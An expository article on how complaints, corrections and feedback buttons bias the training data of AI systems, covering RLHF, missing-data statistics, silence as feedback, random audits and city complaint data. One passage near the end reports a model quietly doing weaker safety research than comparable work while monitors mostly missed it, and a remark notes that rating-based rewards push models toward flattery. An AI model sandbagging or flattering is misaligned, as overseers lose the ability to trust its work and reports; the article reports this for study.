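# Learning from corrections that a system's own failures trigger

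## How a failure becomes a training signal

A failure-triggered correction is feedback on an AI system that exists only because the system failed. For example, a customer complains about a chatbot's answer, a safety driver grabs the wheel of a self-driving car, a company withdraws a bad update, or a programmer writes a new instruction to stop an assistant from repeating a mistake. Such feedback comes from real use and costs the developer little. It is also subject to selection bias, meaning that the cases it includes differ systematically from those it leaves out. The system's own behavior partly determines which cases are included, because a system that fails in different places attracts different complaints.

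A drop in complaints is hard to interpret. Suppose a company counts 30 complaints in the week before an update and 15 in the week after. The update may have halved the number of failures, or the failures may be as common as before but harder to spot, so that half as many users noticed one. Training that aims only at fewer complaints rewards both outcomes equally. Whether learning from such corrections makes a system better or only makes the corrections rarer depends on what happens between the failure and the training data.

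### One request to a coding assistant

When a developer asks a coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands) to make an invoicing program handle refunds, the agent chooses what to do next according to its policy. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its action in a given situation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a function that assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. For the agent, the state is roughly the request, the conversation so far and the files it has opened, and the action is the next stretch of text or the next command. A language model's policy depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and on any instructions it receives at the start of a session.

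The agent edits two files and outputs a message that the work is done, but the new code subtracts every refund twice. So far, the failure exists only in the program.

Someone now has to notice the error. The developer may see the double subtraction while reading the changed lines, or run the program and question a total. An accountant may find it three weeks later. The delay matters because the model may be replaced in the meantime. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, Composer, receives user feedback on a suggested edit in under an hour and can release a new version of the model as often as every five hours. At that rate, up to a hundred newer versions may have been released by the time the accountant finds the error.

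Whoever notices the failure then has to react to it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of logged sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, sorts these reactions into categories. The developer's next message may be a correction ("subtract it once"), a rejection ("undo that") or a failure report ("the totals are wrong now"). Interruptions, where the user halts the agent mid-task, are counted separately. The developer may also write nothing, delete the bad lines and carry on by hand. The dataset can show some of this, because it links each session to the code the developer finally committed and marks which lines came from the agent. Kaufmann and colleagues would call the deletion implicit feedback, because it is a side effect of an action with another purpose, and a message about the error explicit feedback.

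Whether the developer's reaction enters a database depends on settings, contracts, and which button the developer presses. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, does not by default train on its commercial customers' sessions. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes an exception for customers who report feedback or a bug. If they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the feedback command in Claude Code also sends the full conversation, including code. A bad rating in the short survey that sometimes appears during a session sends only the rating. If the user then agrees to share the transcript too, Anthropic keeps it for up to six months and says it will not train on it.

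On consumer accounts, Anthropic trains on sessions when the relevant setting is on, whether or not anyone complained. GitHub, the code-hosting company behind the assistant Copilot, has a similar arrangement from 24 April 2026 for individual plans unless the user opts out, but excludes business and enterprise accounts. The data GitHub says it may collect includes outputs that a user accepted or modified and thumbs ratings. GitHub does not list dismissed outputs separately, though its broader item for interactions with Copilot features could well cover them. When a session enters the data without a complaint, somebody still has to work out from the session whether the agent failed.

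The last step is training. At Cursor, software on the user's machine turns interactions into a signal, which data pipelines carry to the training system. Jackson and colleagues write that each cycle starts with billions of tokens (word fragments) from sessions with the current version. Cursor distills these into rewards, calculates how to adjust the weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. The company tracks, among other things, whether the agent's edits stay in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. The developer who wrote "undo that" has therefore changed the next model very slightly, though the accountant probably has not.

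### Policies, reward models and RLHF

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward actions that earn higher rewards. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. Nobody has a formula for whether advice is helpful or a program is well written, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's judgments.

It usually does so through a reward model, a second trained model that takes an output and returns a score. In the commonest arrangement a person sees two outputs, A and B, and picks one. The reward model $R$ then learns scores that make the recorded picks probable, on the assumption that

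$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(R(B) - R(A))}$$

If the scores are equal, the person is equally likely to pick either one. If A scores one point higher, the person has a 73% chance of picking A, and if A scores two points higher, the chance is 88%.

RLHF alternates between two phases. In one, people judge outputs and the developers refit the reward model. In the other, the policy trains against the reward model's scores, and no person needs to look at the outputs. This saves a lot of human effort, but the reward model has to extrapolate from the outputs people judged to a far larger number they did not, and any peculiarities of the judged sample carry over. For example, a reward model trained only on judgments of crashes has to score wrong totals without direct evidence of how people would judge them.

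A separate reward model is optional. Kaufmann and colleagues mention robotics work in which a human takeover counts directly as a negative reward. With or without a reward model, the source of the human signal determines which outputs it covers.

### What kind of correction it was

Corrections differ in how much they reveal about what the system should have done. A complaint reveals the least about any single output, because it often only marks that output as bad.

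A correction in the narrow sense comes after the act and supplies a better version. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish it from an intervention, in which a human takes over while the system is still acting. The two leave different evidence. After a correction, both the agent's double subtraction and the developer's repair exist, and a trainer can treat them as a comparison in which the repair is preferred. After an intervention, only the human's version exists from the takeover onward. Trainers can only estimate what the system would have done next, and perhaps it would have recovered by itself. They can treat the takeover as evidence that the preceding behavior was poor, which teaches the system what to avoid, or treat what the human did afterwards as a demonstration to imitate, which teaches it how to get out of trouble. They can also combine the two methods.

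Stopping a system without steering it is also an intervention, though a less informative one. We can tell from an emergency stop that someone wanted the robot to halt, but not what it should have done instead. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore consider emergency stops too sparse to train a reward model on their own and class them as a supplement to other feedback.

Rollbacks and rule changes give less specific feedback. In a rollback, a company withdraws a whole version and restores an earlier one, as OpenAI did with an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. This rejects every behavior that changed between the two versions, including improvements, and does not by itself identify which change caused the problem.

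A rule change adds or rewrites a written instruction. Cursor's *Rules*, a guide to the standing instructions that users can give its agent, advises them to "Add rules only when you notice Agent making the same mistake repeatedly." The rule goes at the start of the model's context, the text it works from, and does not change the weights. The deployed system now has a different policy, since it chooses differently in the same situation, but the underlying model keeps its old tendency wherever the rule does not apply. If the rule works, the complaints that prompted it stop, which also removes the evidence that the model still has the tendency.

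### Feedback that does not wait for a failure

Developers also collect judgments on a schedule. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how they usually buy comparisons. A company signs a contract with a data vendor, the two agree on detailed instructions, and workers compare the model's outputs for a set of prompts, often on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The data arrives in weekly batches. A typical contract lasts about six weeks, and one worth around half a million dollars is considered small.

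A worker can compare two excellent answers as readily as two bad ones, so a comparison doesn't require a failure. The preferred answer only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong. Because the data include successes as well as failures, the reward model is trained on examples of good output, including in areas where the policy already does well.

Developers generally want these comparisons to be on-policy, meaning that the judged outputs come from the model they are training. Lambert notes that the field uses the term loosely here, for outputs from the current family of models, whereas in reinforcement learning it means outputs from the most recent version. Failure-triggered corrections are on-policy with almost no extra effort if they arrive quickly, because people complain about the version they are using.

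Thumbs buttons fall between paid comparisons and complaints because the company offers them on every response, good or bad, but the user decides when pressing one is worth the effort.

A random audit removes that choice. The company picks outputs at random, say one in a thousand, and has someone check them whether or not anybody complained. Every output then has a known probability of entering the data, called its propensity. The checks themselves can still be wrong, because paid workers tend to reward length and flattery, and a hurried auditor can miss a double subtraction just as the developer did.

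### Three problems that share the word "bias"

When people call failure-triggered data biased they may mean any of three things, which have different causes and call for different repairs.

Some failures are never recorded, so the model keeps making the same mistakes. If nobody notices the refund error, or the person who notices it doesn't report it, the training data has no example of it. The reporting rate $e(x)$ is the probability that a failure in situation $x$ leads to a recorded correction, and it varies with the situation.

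A developer who accepts the refund code without comment may have checked it and found it sound, but may also have skimmed it, repaired it by hand, or given up on the tool. The trainer has to decide how to treat such sessions, even if only by leaving them out. Counting silence as approval is worse than losing the refund error, because it turns the faulty code into a positive example.

The mix of recorded cases also changes when the policy changes. Write $p(x)$ for how often situation $x$ comes up and $f_\pi(x)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ fails in it. If complaints arise only from real failures, the share of recorded corrections that concern $x$ is proportional to

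$$p(x)\, f_\pi(x)\, e(x)$$

The middle factor, how often the agent fails, depends on the policy. Suppose refunds and date handling come up equally often, users report failures in both at the same rate, and the agent fails on 20% of refund tasks and 5% of date tasks. Then four in five corrections concern refunds. The company trains on them, and the failure rate falls to 2% on refunds and stays at 5% on dates. Now only two in seven corrections concern refunds, even though users bring the same tasks and are just as likely to report a failure. A team that treated the new data as a measure of what users need would wrongly conclude that refunds had become a minor matter. If it then trained only on that data, the agent would see few refund examples and might lose what it had learned about them.

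The policy can also affect the data by not acting. An agent that declined every refund task would never receive a complaint about refund code. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes a similar problem in the courts, where one can observe whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if the judge granted release.

Better reporting tools help reduce unrecorded failures and make a lack of reports somewhat easier to interpret. They don't stop the mix from shifting, which would happen even if every user reported every failure within a minute.

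### Missing at random and missing not at random

Statisticians distinguish missing data that a careful analyst can correct for from missing data that can't be corrected for using the data alone. The terms for this distinction go back to a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin. Here, the missing data is a verdict on whether each session went fine, crashed, or went wrong without a visible error.

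Verdicts are missing at random when the chance that one is missing depends only on things the company has recorded. For example, the company might have 800 Python sessions, of which 10% fail, and 200 COBOL sessions, of which 40% fail, for an overall failure rate of 16%. Reviewers check half the Python sessions and a tenth of the COBOL sessions, chosen randomly within each language. If the checked sessions are typical, the reviewers find 40 failures among 400 Python sessions and 8 among 20 COBOL sessions. The raw rate is 48 in 420, about 11%, which is too low because COBOL is underrepresented. But the company knows the language of every session, so it can weight the 10% and 40% by each language's true share of sessions and recover the 16%.

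Verdicts are missing not at random when the chance that a verdict is missing depends on the verdict itself, even after the analyst has accounted for everything on record. Suppose the company drops its reviewers and relies on users to report failures. Of the 80 Python failures, 40 crash on the user's machine and 40 give a slightly wrong total. Users report 36 of the crashes and 4 of the wrong totals, so crashes make up 90% of the reported failures but only half of the actual ones. Whether a failure is reported depends on what kind of failure it is, which is what the company wanted to learn. Weighting by language doesn't correct this, since all 80 sessions are in Python. Weighting by time of day or session length doesn't help either if those have no bearing on which errors users notice.

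In symbols, let $r$ mark which values are missing, $v$ stand for all the values and $v^O$ for the observed ones. As *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021) restates Rubin's condition, values are missing at random if

$$f(r \mid v) = f(r \mid v^O)$$

so that the unobserved values add nothing to a prediction of what is missing. Rubin's own version concerns the pattern of holes that actually occurred. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) traces how later authors, often while citing Rubin, demanded it of every pattern that could have occurred. A company that means to apply one correction method to each new week of data wants the stronger version.

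*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes Rubin's condition as the "weakest simple condition" under which an analyst can ignore the process that caused the missing data and still draw correct inferences. The same paper notes that the condition can't be tested from the data, because the values that would expose a violation are the missing ones. A random audit avoids this problem by design, because the company selects the cases at random and knows the odds of selection. Complaints offer no such guarantee. People make them because of the verdict, so it is safest to presume that the unobserved data are missing not at random. To correct for that, the company needs to know how $e(x)$ varies with the kind of failure, which it can't learn from the complaints alone.

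## Who complains, and what silence means

A genuine complaint takes two events: the system fails, and somebody reports it. Write $f(x)$ for the probability of failure in situation $x$ and $e(x)$, as before, for the reporting rate. Complaints can come from failures or from answers that were fine, so

$$P(\text{complaint} \mid x) = e(x)\,f(x) + P(\text{complaint} \mid \text{no failure}, x)\,(1 - f(x))$$

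If nobody ever complains about a sound answer, the second term vanishes and the complaint rate is just $e(x)\,f(x)$.

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers containing code and 10,000 containing advice each month, and 5% of each kind fail. Broken code usually doesn't run, so users report 20% of those failures. Subtly wrong advice reads much like good advice, so users report only 2%. After the company trains on the complaints, the model writes broken code half as often but gives bad advice more often.

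| | Failures before | Complaints before | Failures after | Complaints after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken code | 500 | 100 | 250 | 50 |
| Wrong advice | 500 | 10 | 800 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 | 1,050 | 66 |

Complaints fall by 40% while failures rise by 5%. Using the first month's overall reporting rate of 11% doesn't correct for this, because dividing the 66 complaints by 0.11 gives an estimate of 600 failures, when there were 1,050. The overall rate has dropped to 6.3% because more of the failures are now of a kind people seldom report. A trainer who cared only about the complaint count could replace one crash with nine pieces of wrong advice and still reduce the expected number of complaints from 0.2 to 0.18.

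A company that knew both rates could divide each count by its rate and recover the 250 and 800 failures. The advice figure would still be uncertain, because chance alone would typically move a monthly count of 16 complaints by about four, or 200 failures, in either direction. The rise from 10 to 16 complaints could easily be due to chance.

Now let people complain about sound answers too, with probability $g(x)$. A tiny $g$ matters because most answers are sound. If one good piece of advice in a thousand draws a complaint, the 9,500 good ones in the first month produce about as many complaints as the 500 bad ones. Worse, the complaint rate is now $g + (e - g)f$, so if $g$ is larger than $e$, complaints fall as failures rise. That isn't far-fetched for advice. Someone who hears that their business plan is weak may object to a perfectly good answer, and someone who wrongly hears that it is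 brilliant probably won't. (Training that uses such ratings as a reward would push the model toward praise.)

### The button matters too

The reporting rate $e$ is the product of several smaller rates. If 40% of users notice a failure, a quarter of those try to report it, and half of those find the form, $e$ is 5%. Redesigning the form can therefore double or halve the number of complaints even if the model stays the same.

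In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no way for users to give feedback on those features. Some of the others accepted feedback on the website but not in the mobile app. Forms that listed common problems to choose from always covered output quality, such as relevance or accuracy, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content.

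The same team then asked 13 eBay users to imagine a problem and report it through a prototype. Those reporting an unhelpful answer readily used the thumbs. Some of those with a more serious problem took the thumbs for a voting button and instead looked for a report option in the menus or a link to customer support. A study of 13 people acting out a scenario can't establish how common this is. But it suggests that severity doesn't guarantee a high $e(x)$ in the data that trainers see, since the most serious complaints may go to customer support or lawyers instead.

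### Learning from positive and unlabeled examples

A company that has only complaints has some outputs marked as failures and none marked as successes. Statisticians call this positive and unlabeled data. The positives are the confirmed failures, and the unlabeled outputs include both sound ones and failures that nobody reported. An ordinary classifier trained to separate the two groups learns to predict complaints, $e(x)f(x)$, rather than failures.

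If $e$ is the same everywhere, every failure rate shrinks by the same factor, so their ratios and order don't change. Suppose 1% of refund tasks and 3% of date tasks draw complaints. Then date tasks fail three times as often, whatever $e$ is. To get the actual rates, the company needs to know $e$, which it could measure in a situation where the system always fails. Perhaps the assistant can't open a certain file format, and 12% of the people who try it complain. Since $f = 1$ there, $e$ must be 12%, which puts the failure rate at about 8% for refunds and 25% for dates. But a total breakdown is easier to notice than a wrong date, so the constant-$e$ assumption looks weakest where the company would want to measure $e$.

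If $e$ varies in an unknown way, complaint rates reveal very little about failure rates. In the opening example, complaints follow 1% of code answers and 0.1% of advice answers. Code might fail ten times as often as advice, with equal reporting. The two might fail equally often, as they do in the example. Or code might fail 1% of the time and users report every case, while advice fails 10% of the time and users report one case in a hundred. All three possibilities fit the complaint rates perfectly, and a billion more conversations would only measure those rates more exactly. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) describes the same problem for cities that rely on residents to report flooded basements and fallen trees, where no method can distinguish an event that nobody reported from one that never happened without further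 assumptions.

Complaints still support two limited conclusions. If there are no false complaints, the failure rate is at least the complaint rate. And if $e(x)$ stays fixed for each kind of answer between two versions of the model, a change in complaints about one kind reflects a change in its failures, even though $e$ is unknown. Code complaints halved because code failures halved, and the six extra advice complaints show that advice failures rose, though not necessarily by how much. The second conclusion doesn't hold for an update that replaces crashes with wrong totals, because such an update lowers $e$.

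### Correcting thumbs ratings with a guess about the raters

A thumbs-up button marks some outputs as good, but it also introduces a second unknown reporting rate. If 1,000 answers get 20 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down, perhaps 40% of the answers are good and all users rate 5% of the time. But the counts would be the same if 80% were good, satisfied users rated 2.5% of the time, and dissatisfied users rated 15% of the time. Two counts can't determine three unknowns (the share of good answers and the two reporting rates), so estimating quality requires information from outside the data.

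Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested how much an educated guess about response rates can help. They took 20,000 answers from a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every answer. About 62% scored at least 7 out of 10, which they counted as good. They sorted the answers by topic, dropped about half because they fitted no topic, and simulated sparse ratings on the rest. In the simulation, satisfied users rated 2% to 12% of the time, depending on the topic. Dissatisfied users rated more often, by a factor that also varied by topic, up to a limit the researchers set.

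With the limit at ten, the plain average of the ratings put quality at 26%, which is 36 points too low. Inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to ratings from topics where few people respond, was still 25 points off. The paper's hierarchical model estimates response rates and quality for each topic, pulling estimates for topics with little data toward the general pattern. It put quality at 55%, about eight points off, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

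Across the full range of limits tested, from one to thirty, the abstract reports errors of 25 to 43 points for the plain average and 4 to 13 for the hierarchical model. But in the detailed results, the plain average's error starts at 2.5 points, when satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often. The hierarchical model does worse in that case, at 12.5 points, because it corrects for a bias that isn't there.

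Most of the improvement comes from assuming that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users rate about two and a half times as often. A version of the model with much vaguer assumptions was off by 33 points. The 7% is also the exact average of the simulator's 2% to 12% range, which made the test easier. The simulated users made it easier too, because they rated honestly and rated about 17% of answers, compared with the paper's estimate of 0.5% to 5% in real deployments.

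For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the two assumptions from the company's dashboard, supposing that roughly half the answers are good. They argue that this is harmless if true quality lies anywhere between 30% and 70%. But if a product gets two thumbs down for every thumbs up and half its answers are good, dissatisfied users respond twice as often as satisfied ones. If 90% are good, dissatisfied users respond 18 times as often, and a model set to a factor of two would estimate quality far below the truth. The method infers quality from knowledge of how raters behave, so it is useful to a company that already has that knowledge.

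### Complaints inside the conversation

Many users never press a feedback button but tell the chatbot that it got something wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such reactions in two public collections of chat logs. LMSYS comes from a site where people test models against each other, and WildChat from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. The researchers labeled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages, most of it negative. Praise was rare, and in LMSYS much of it came from people who were coaxing a model into harmful answers and congratulated it when it complied.

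Collecting training data at scale required a model to spot the feedback. In the hand-labeled conversations, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. So the number of complaints that reach the training data depends on how often the model detects them as well as how often users make them.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps. For each answer that drew a complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote two replacements, one based on the original answer and the complaint, the other based only on the original request. A reward model compared the two. On the LMSYS data, it rated the replacement based on the complaint higher 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, and 19% of the time when it was not.

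The team also trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on rewritten answers from each log collection, which gives four comparisons. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, the complaint-informed rewrites gave the best result in three of the four. On WildBench, where requests are longer and harder, they gave the worst result of the rewriting methods in all four. Mistral trained on WildChat data scored 32 with them and 56 with fresh answers to randomly chosen conversations. Random conversations also came out ahead on WildBench in the other three comparisons, which counts against the expectation that complaints pick out the most useful training examples.

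In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) think the evaluation is at fault. They took good answers to 500 hard questions and had a model write four faulty versions of each. One version reversed cause and effect, one left out a crucial detail, one swapped a name or number, and one flipped a logical condition. This gave them 2,000 answers with known errors. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with and without feedback explaining the fix.

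Gemini 3 Flash, the larger model, repaired 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with it. Qwen3-8B, the smaller one, improved from under half to roughly four-fifths. Feedback that indicated only that something was wrong, which is about what a thumbs-down conveys, helped less, adding 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller. On 1,000 complaints from real conversations, full feedback raised the repair rate from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller.

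Yet when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the larger model's two revisions of the planted errors, it chose the one made without feedback more often (38% against 27%, the rest ties). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the error and the other hadn't, making the first the right choice. For the larger model's revisions, the judge chose correctly 55% of the time on planted errors and 34% on real complaints. It tended to favor polished writing over fixing the error. Judges also did worse on errors that a model of similar ability couldn't fix unaided, which makes sense, because a judge that misses an error can't credit a revision for fixing it.

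This undercuts the 48% and 19% results fairly well, but it does less to explain the poor WildBench scores, which come from new questions rather than the answers people complained about. The 19% was already weak evidence against feedback, because a reward model that hasn't seen the complaint can't account for what the user wanted. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also only had models revise answers and didn't train any. Their evidence is weaker for real complaints than for planted errors, because human checks agreed poorly with the automatic verdict on whether a revision had fixed a real complaint (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, against 0.81 for planted errors). A complaint does help a model repair the answer it was about, but it is still unclear whether training on many complaints makes the next model better.

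The model used for filtering judged that only 48% of the real complaints contained something that should apply to everyone asking the same question. The rest reflected the user's taste or circumstances, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That user is right to object, but a trainer who counts the recipe as a failure teaches the model being trained to make pasta vegan for everyone.

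### What silence means

In the first month of the opening example, 19,890 of the 20,000 answers draw no complaint, and 890 of those are failures. Counting silence as approval would label those 890 failures as good answers, about eight times the number of complaints.

How much should silence reassure anyone? By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{silence}, x) = \frac{f(x)\,(1 - e(x))}{1 - e(x)\,f(x)}$$

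When users don't report a failure, the probability that code failed drops from 5% to 4.0%. For advice, where users report only one failure in fifty, the probability barely changes, dropping to 4.9%.

Silence can carry much more information when somebody is watching every action. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), volunteers trained a cartoon dog to chase off rats that appeared from different sides of the screen. After each move, the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Some trainers punished wrong moves and did nothing after right ones. Others rewarded right moves and ignored wrong ones, as many real dog trainers do. If the dog took the second group's silence for approval, it would treat every mistake as a correct move.

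Their model of a trainer has three numbers. The trainer misjudges a move with probability $\epsilon$, stays silent after a move that seems right with probability $\mu^+$, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability $\mu^-$. Then

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\epsilon)\mu^+ + \epsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \epsilon\mu^+ + (1-\epsilon)\mu^-$$

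Suppose a dog's trainer misjudges 5% of its moves, and stays silent after 10% of the moves they judge right ($\mu^+ = 0.1$) and 90% of those they judge wrong ($\mu^- = 0.9$). Silence then follows 14% of right moves and 86% of wrong ones. If a move had an even chance of being right, silence lowers that chance to 14%. If the two $\mu$ values are swapped, silence raises it to 86%. If they are equal, silence gives no information about whether the move was right.

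In 125 of 227 sessions with volunteers, silence mostly meant "wrong", and in only 6 did it mostly mean "right". The trainer usually responded to both right and wrong moves in 93 sessions and rarely responded to anything in the other 3. The researchers had recruited partly through dog-training groups, which surely inflated the 125. In three further studies with paid online workers, trainers usually responded to both kinds of move in 446 of 519 sessions, while silence meant "wrong" in 59 and "right" in 4. A company that counts silence as approval is therefore assuming a habit that was very rare in both groups, though these trainers had a reward button at hand and no other work to do.

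The learning algorithm, called I-SABL, doesn't know a trainer's habits in advance. It works them out from situations where explicit feedback has already shown which move is right. If the trainer has rewarded the dog for running left when the rat comes from the left, the algorithm can look back at how often silence followed that move and how often it followed others. If silence came mainly after the wrong moves, it probably means "wrong" in other situations as well. For each situation the algorithm then picks the action $a$ with the highest score

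$$\alpha\,(n_a^{\text{reward}} - n_a^{\text{punish}}) + \beta\, n_a^{\text{silence}}$$

where each $n$ counts how often that response followed the action. The weight $\alpha$ is positive as long as the trainer is right more often than wrong. The weight $\beta$ averages over possible trainers, giving more say to those whose habits fit the record so far, and comes out negative if silence seems to mean "wrong". A new choice of actions changes which past moves count as right, so the algorithm recalculates the weights and repeats until its choices settle.

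An earlier version, SABL, needs someone to specify the trainer's habits. When set to ignore silence, it learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions, while two algorithms that treated feedback as a numerical reward did so in 17% and 19%. A separate study compared SABL with I-SABL. I-SABL learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions, significantly more often than SABL, and in fewer moves. The gain appeared late in training, once I-SABL had received enough explicit feedback to infer what silence meant.

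This is hard to apply to a deployed product. The volunteers watched the dog every two seconds, but most users don't intend to check every line of an answer, and a user who misses an error stays silent for reasons unrelated to training habits. A product also gets ratings from many people at once, each of whom may give only two a year. Even a single trainer's habits can change. In one volunteer study, 7% of sessions began with the trainer ignoring mistakes and ended with the trainer punishing them, perhaps because mistakes had become rare enough to stand out.

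### Checking outputs at random

A random audit can measure the reporting rate itself. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen advice answers from the first month and find 50 failures. That puts the failure rate at 5%, give or take about 1.4 points at the usual 95% confidence. Complaints followed 0.1% of advice answers, so the reporting rate is

$$e(x) = \frac{P(\text{complaint} \mid x)}{P(\text{failure} \mid x)} = \frac{0.001}{0.05} = 2\%$$

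Dividing the two rates estimates $e$ from every complaint in the month, and the company can keep adding complaints for as long as the model stays the same. This method assumes that false complaints are rare or that someone has removed them. Estimating $e$ by counting how many of the 50 audited failures had drawn a complaint would be a mistake, because the expected number is only one.

An audit of the same size after the update should find about 25 failures per 1,000 code answers and 80 per 1,000 advice answers. That would be enough to establish that code improved and advice got worse, which the 66 complaints couldn't do, but not that total failures rose from 1,000 to 1,050, because the margin of error on the total is around 200. Auditing one answer in a thousand would be nearly useless at this scale, since 20 checks would find one failure on average. A company with a limited budget can check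 more answers where it expects few complaints, provided it records each answer's chance of being checked and weights the results to match.

Reviewers' own mistakes distort the estimate. If they miss two in five of the advice errors, they find 30 in 1,000 rather than 50, and the company concludes that its users are better at reporting than they are. Automated checkers miss errors too. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done poorer work on some safety research than on comparable tasks, without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. Weak research looks a lot like an honest attempt at a hard problem, so checking more of it with the same monitors wouldn't have helped much. OpenAI measured the gap by giving the model matched tasks under different descriptions and comparing the scores, which doesn't require anyone to spot the fault in a single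 piece of work.

### Counting repeat reports

Cities have long dealt with selective complaints. In New York, most building inspections follow calls to the city's 311 complaint line, according to *Estimating reporting bias in 311 complaint data*, so a problem nobody reports is less likely to appear in the data or be fixed promptly. Sending inspectors everywhere at random would be expensive, but in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) estimated reporting rates from the complaints alone. Their method works as long as several people can report the same incident.

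The first report of a fallen tree proves that the tree is down. From then on the city knows there is something to report, and every further report reveals how readily people in that place report such things. The researchers start the clock just after the first report and stop it when the city inspects the tree or starts work on it, or after a fixed period if neither has happened. If reports arrive independently at a steady rate $\lambda$, the best estimate is

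$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\text{repeat reports}}{\text{total time on the clock}}$$

Suppose the city watches 40 fallen trees for five days each and receives 50 repeat reports. That is 50 reports in 200 tree-days, or one every four days per tree, so $\lambda = 0.25$ per day. On the same assumptions, the first report also took four days on average to arrive, even though nobody recorded when the trees fell. A tree that lies in the road for $T$ days draws at least one report with probability $1 - \exp(-\lambda T)$, or about 71% for five days. This probability is the reporting rate $e(x)$. The count must exclude first reports because every incident in the data has one by definition, and including them would make even the quietest neighborhood look responsive.

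The method, applied to about 220,000 requests about New York street trees, showed that residents report urgent problems sooner and that reporting delays vary greatly by location. The estimated delay before the first report of one typical kind of hazardous tree was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. For a root or sidewalk problem, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Some neighborhoods reported similar incidents three times as fast as others, and in New York richer, whiter and more educated areas tended to be faster. A larger dataset from Chicago also showed big differences between neighborhoods.

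The researchers tested the method using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020. They knew roughly when the trees had come down, so they could compare actual reporting delays with predicted ones. The correlation was 0.88 for averages over groups of similar incidents but only 0.20 for single incidents, so the method is much better at comparing kinds of incident than at estimating when a particular tree fell. The model also had to allow for incidents that never receive a second report, which it estimated were about two-thirds of the total.

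Liu, Bhandaram and Garg say the method suits public incidents with independent witnesses, and they name software bug reports as another possible use. It fits poorly with private incidents such as bed bugs in an apartment. Most chatbot failures are private in this sense, because one person sees one bad answer, but some are shared. If an assistant gives everyone who asks the same outdated tax threshold, the first complaint exposes the error, and the company can search its logs for everyone else who received it and count how many of them complained. That gives a direct estimate of $e$ for errors of that kind. The company can't do this for an error that no user ever reports, because the search starts with a complaint.

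## Why a system that stops acting stops learning

A system gets no feedback on actions it never took, even with better reporting tools. A bank that turns down a loan application won't find out whether the applicant would have repaid. This is one-sided feedback, where the system sees the outcome only if it takes one particular action, here granting the loan. Spam filters have the same problem because few people check the messages a filter hides, and recommenders get no reaction to films they don't show.

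If the bank lends to someone who can't repay, it records the default and can use it to train the next model. But if it turns away someone who would have repaid, nothing in its records shows that the decision was a mistake.

### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) turned the problem into a game in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. Apples arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts whether each is good (1) or rotten (0). It tastes the apples it predicts are good, which reveals whether they are, and throws the rest away without learning anything about them. Tasting a rotten apple or throwing away a good one counts as one mistake.

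Assume for now that some rule sorts the apples perfectly and that the learner has this rule on its list of candidates. Take a learner for the ordinary game, which reveals every apple's true label after the prediction, and suppose it never tastes more than $M_+$ rotten apples or throws away more than $M_-$ good ones. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate a result that Helmbold, Littlestone and Long published in 2000. It converts this learner into one for apple tasting whose expected number of mistakes over $T$ apples is at most

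$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

With a small probability $p$, the new learner tastes an apple it would otherwise throw away. These extra tastings add at most $pT$ mistakes on average. The learner wrongly rejects about $1/p$ good apples before it tastes one and discovers its error, and it has at most $M_-$ such errors to discover. The total is at most $M_+ + pT + M_-/p$, which is smallest when $p = \sqrt{M_-/T}$.

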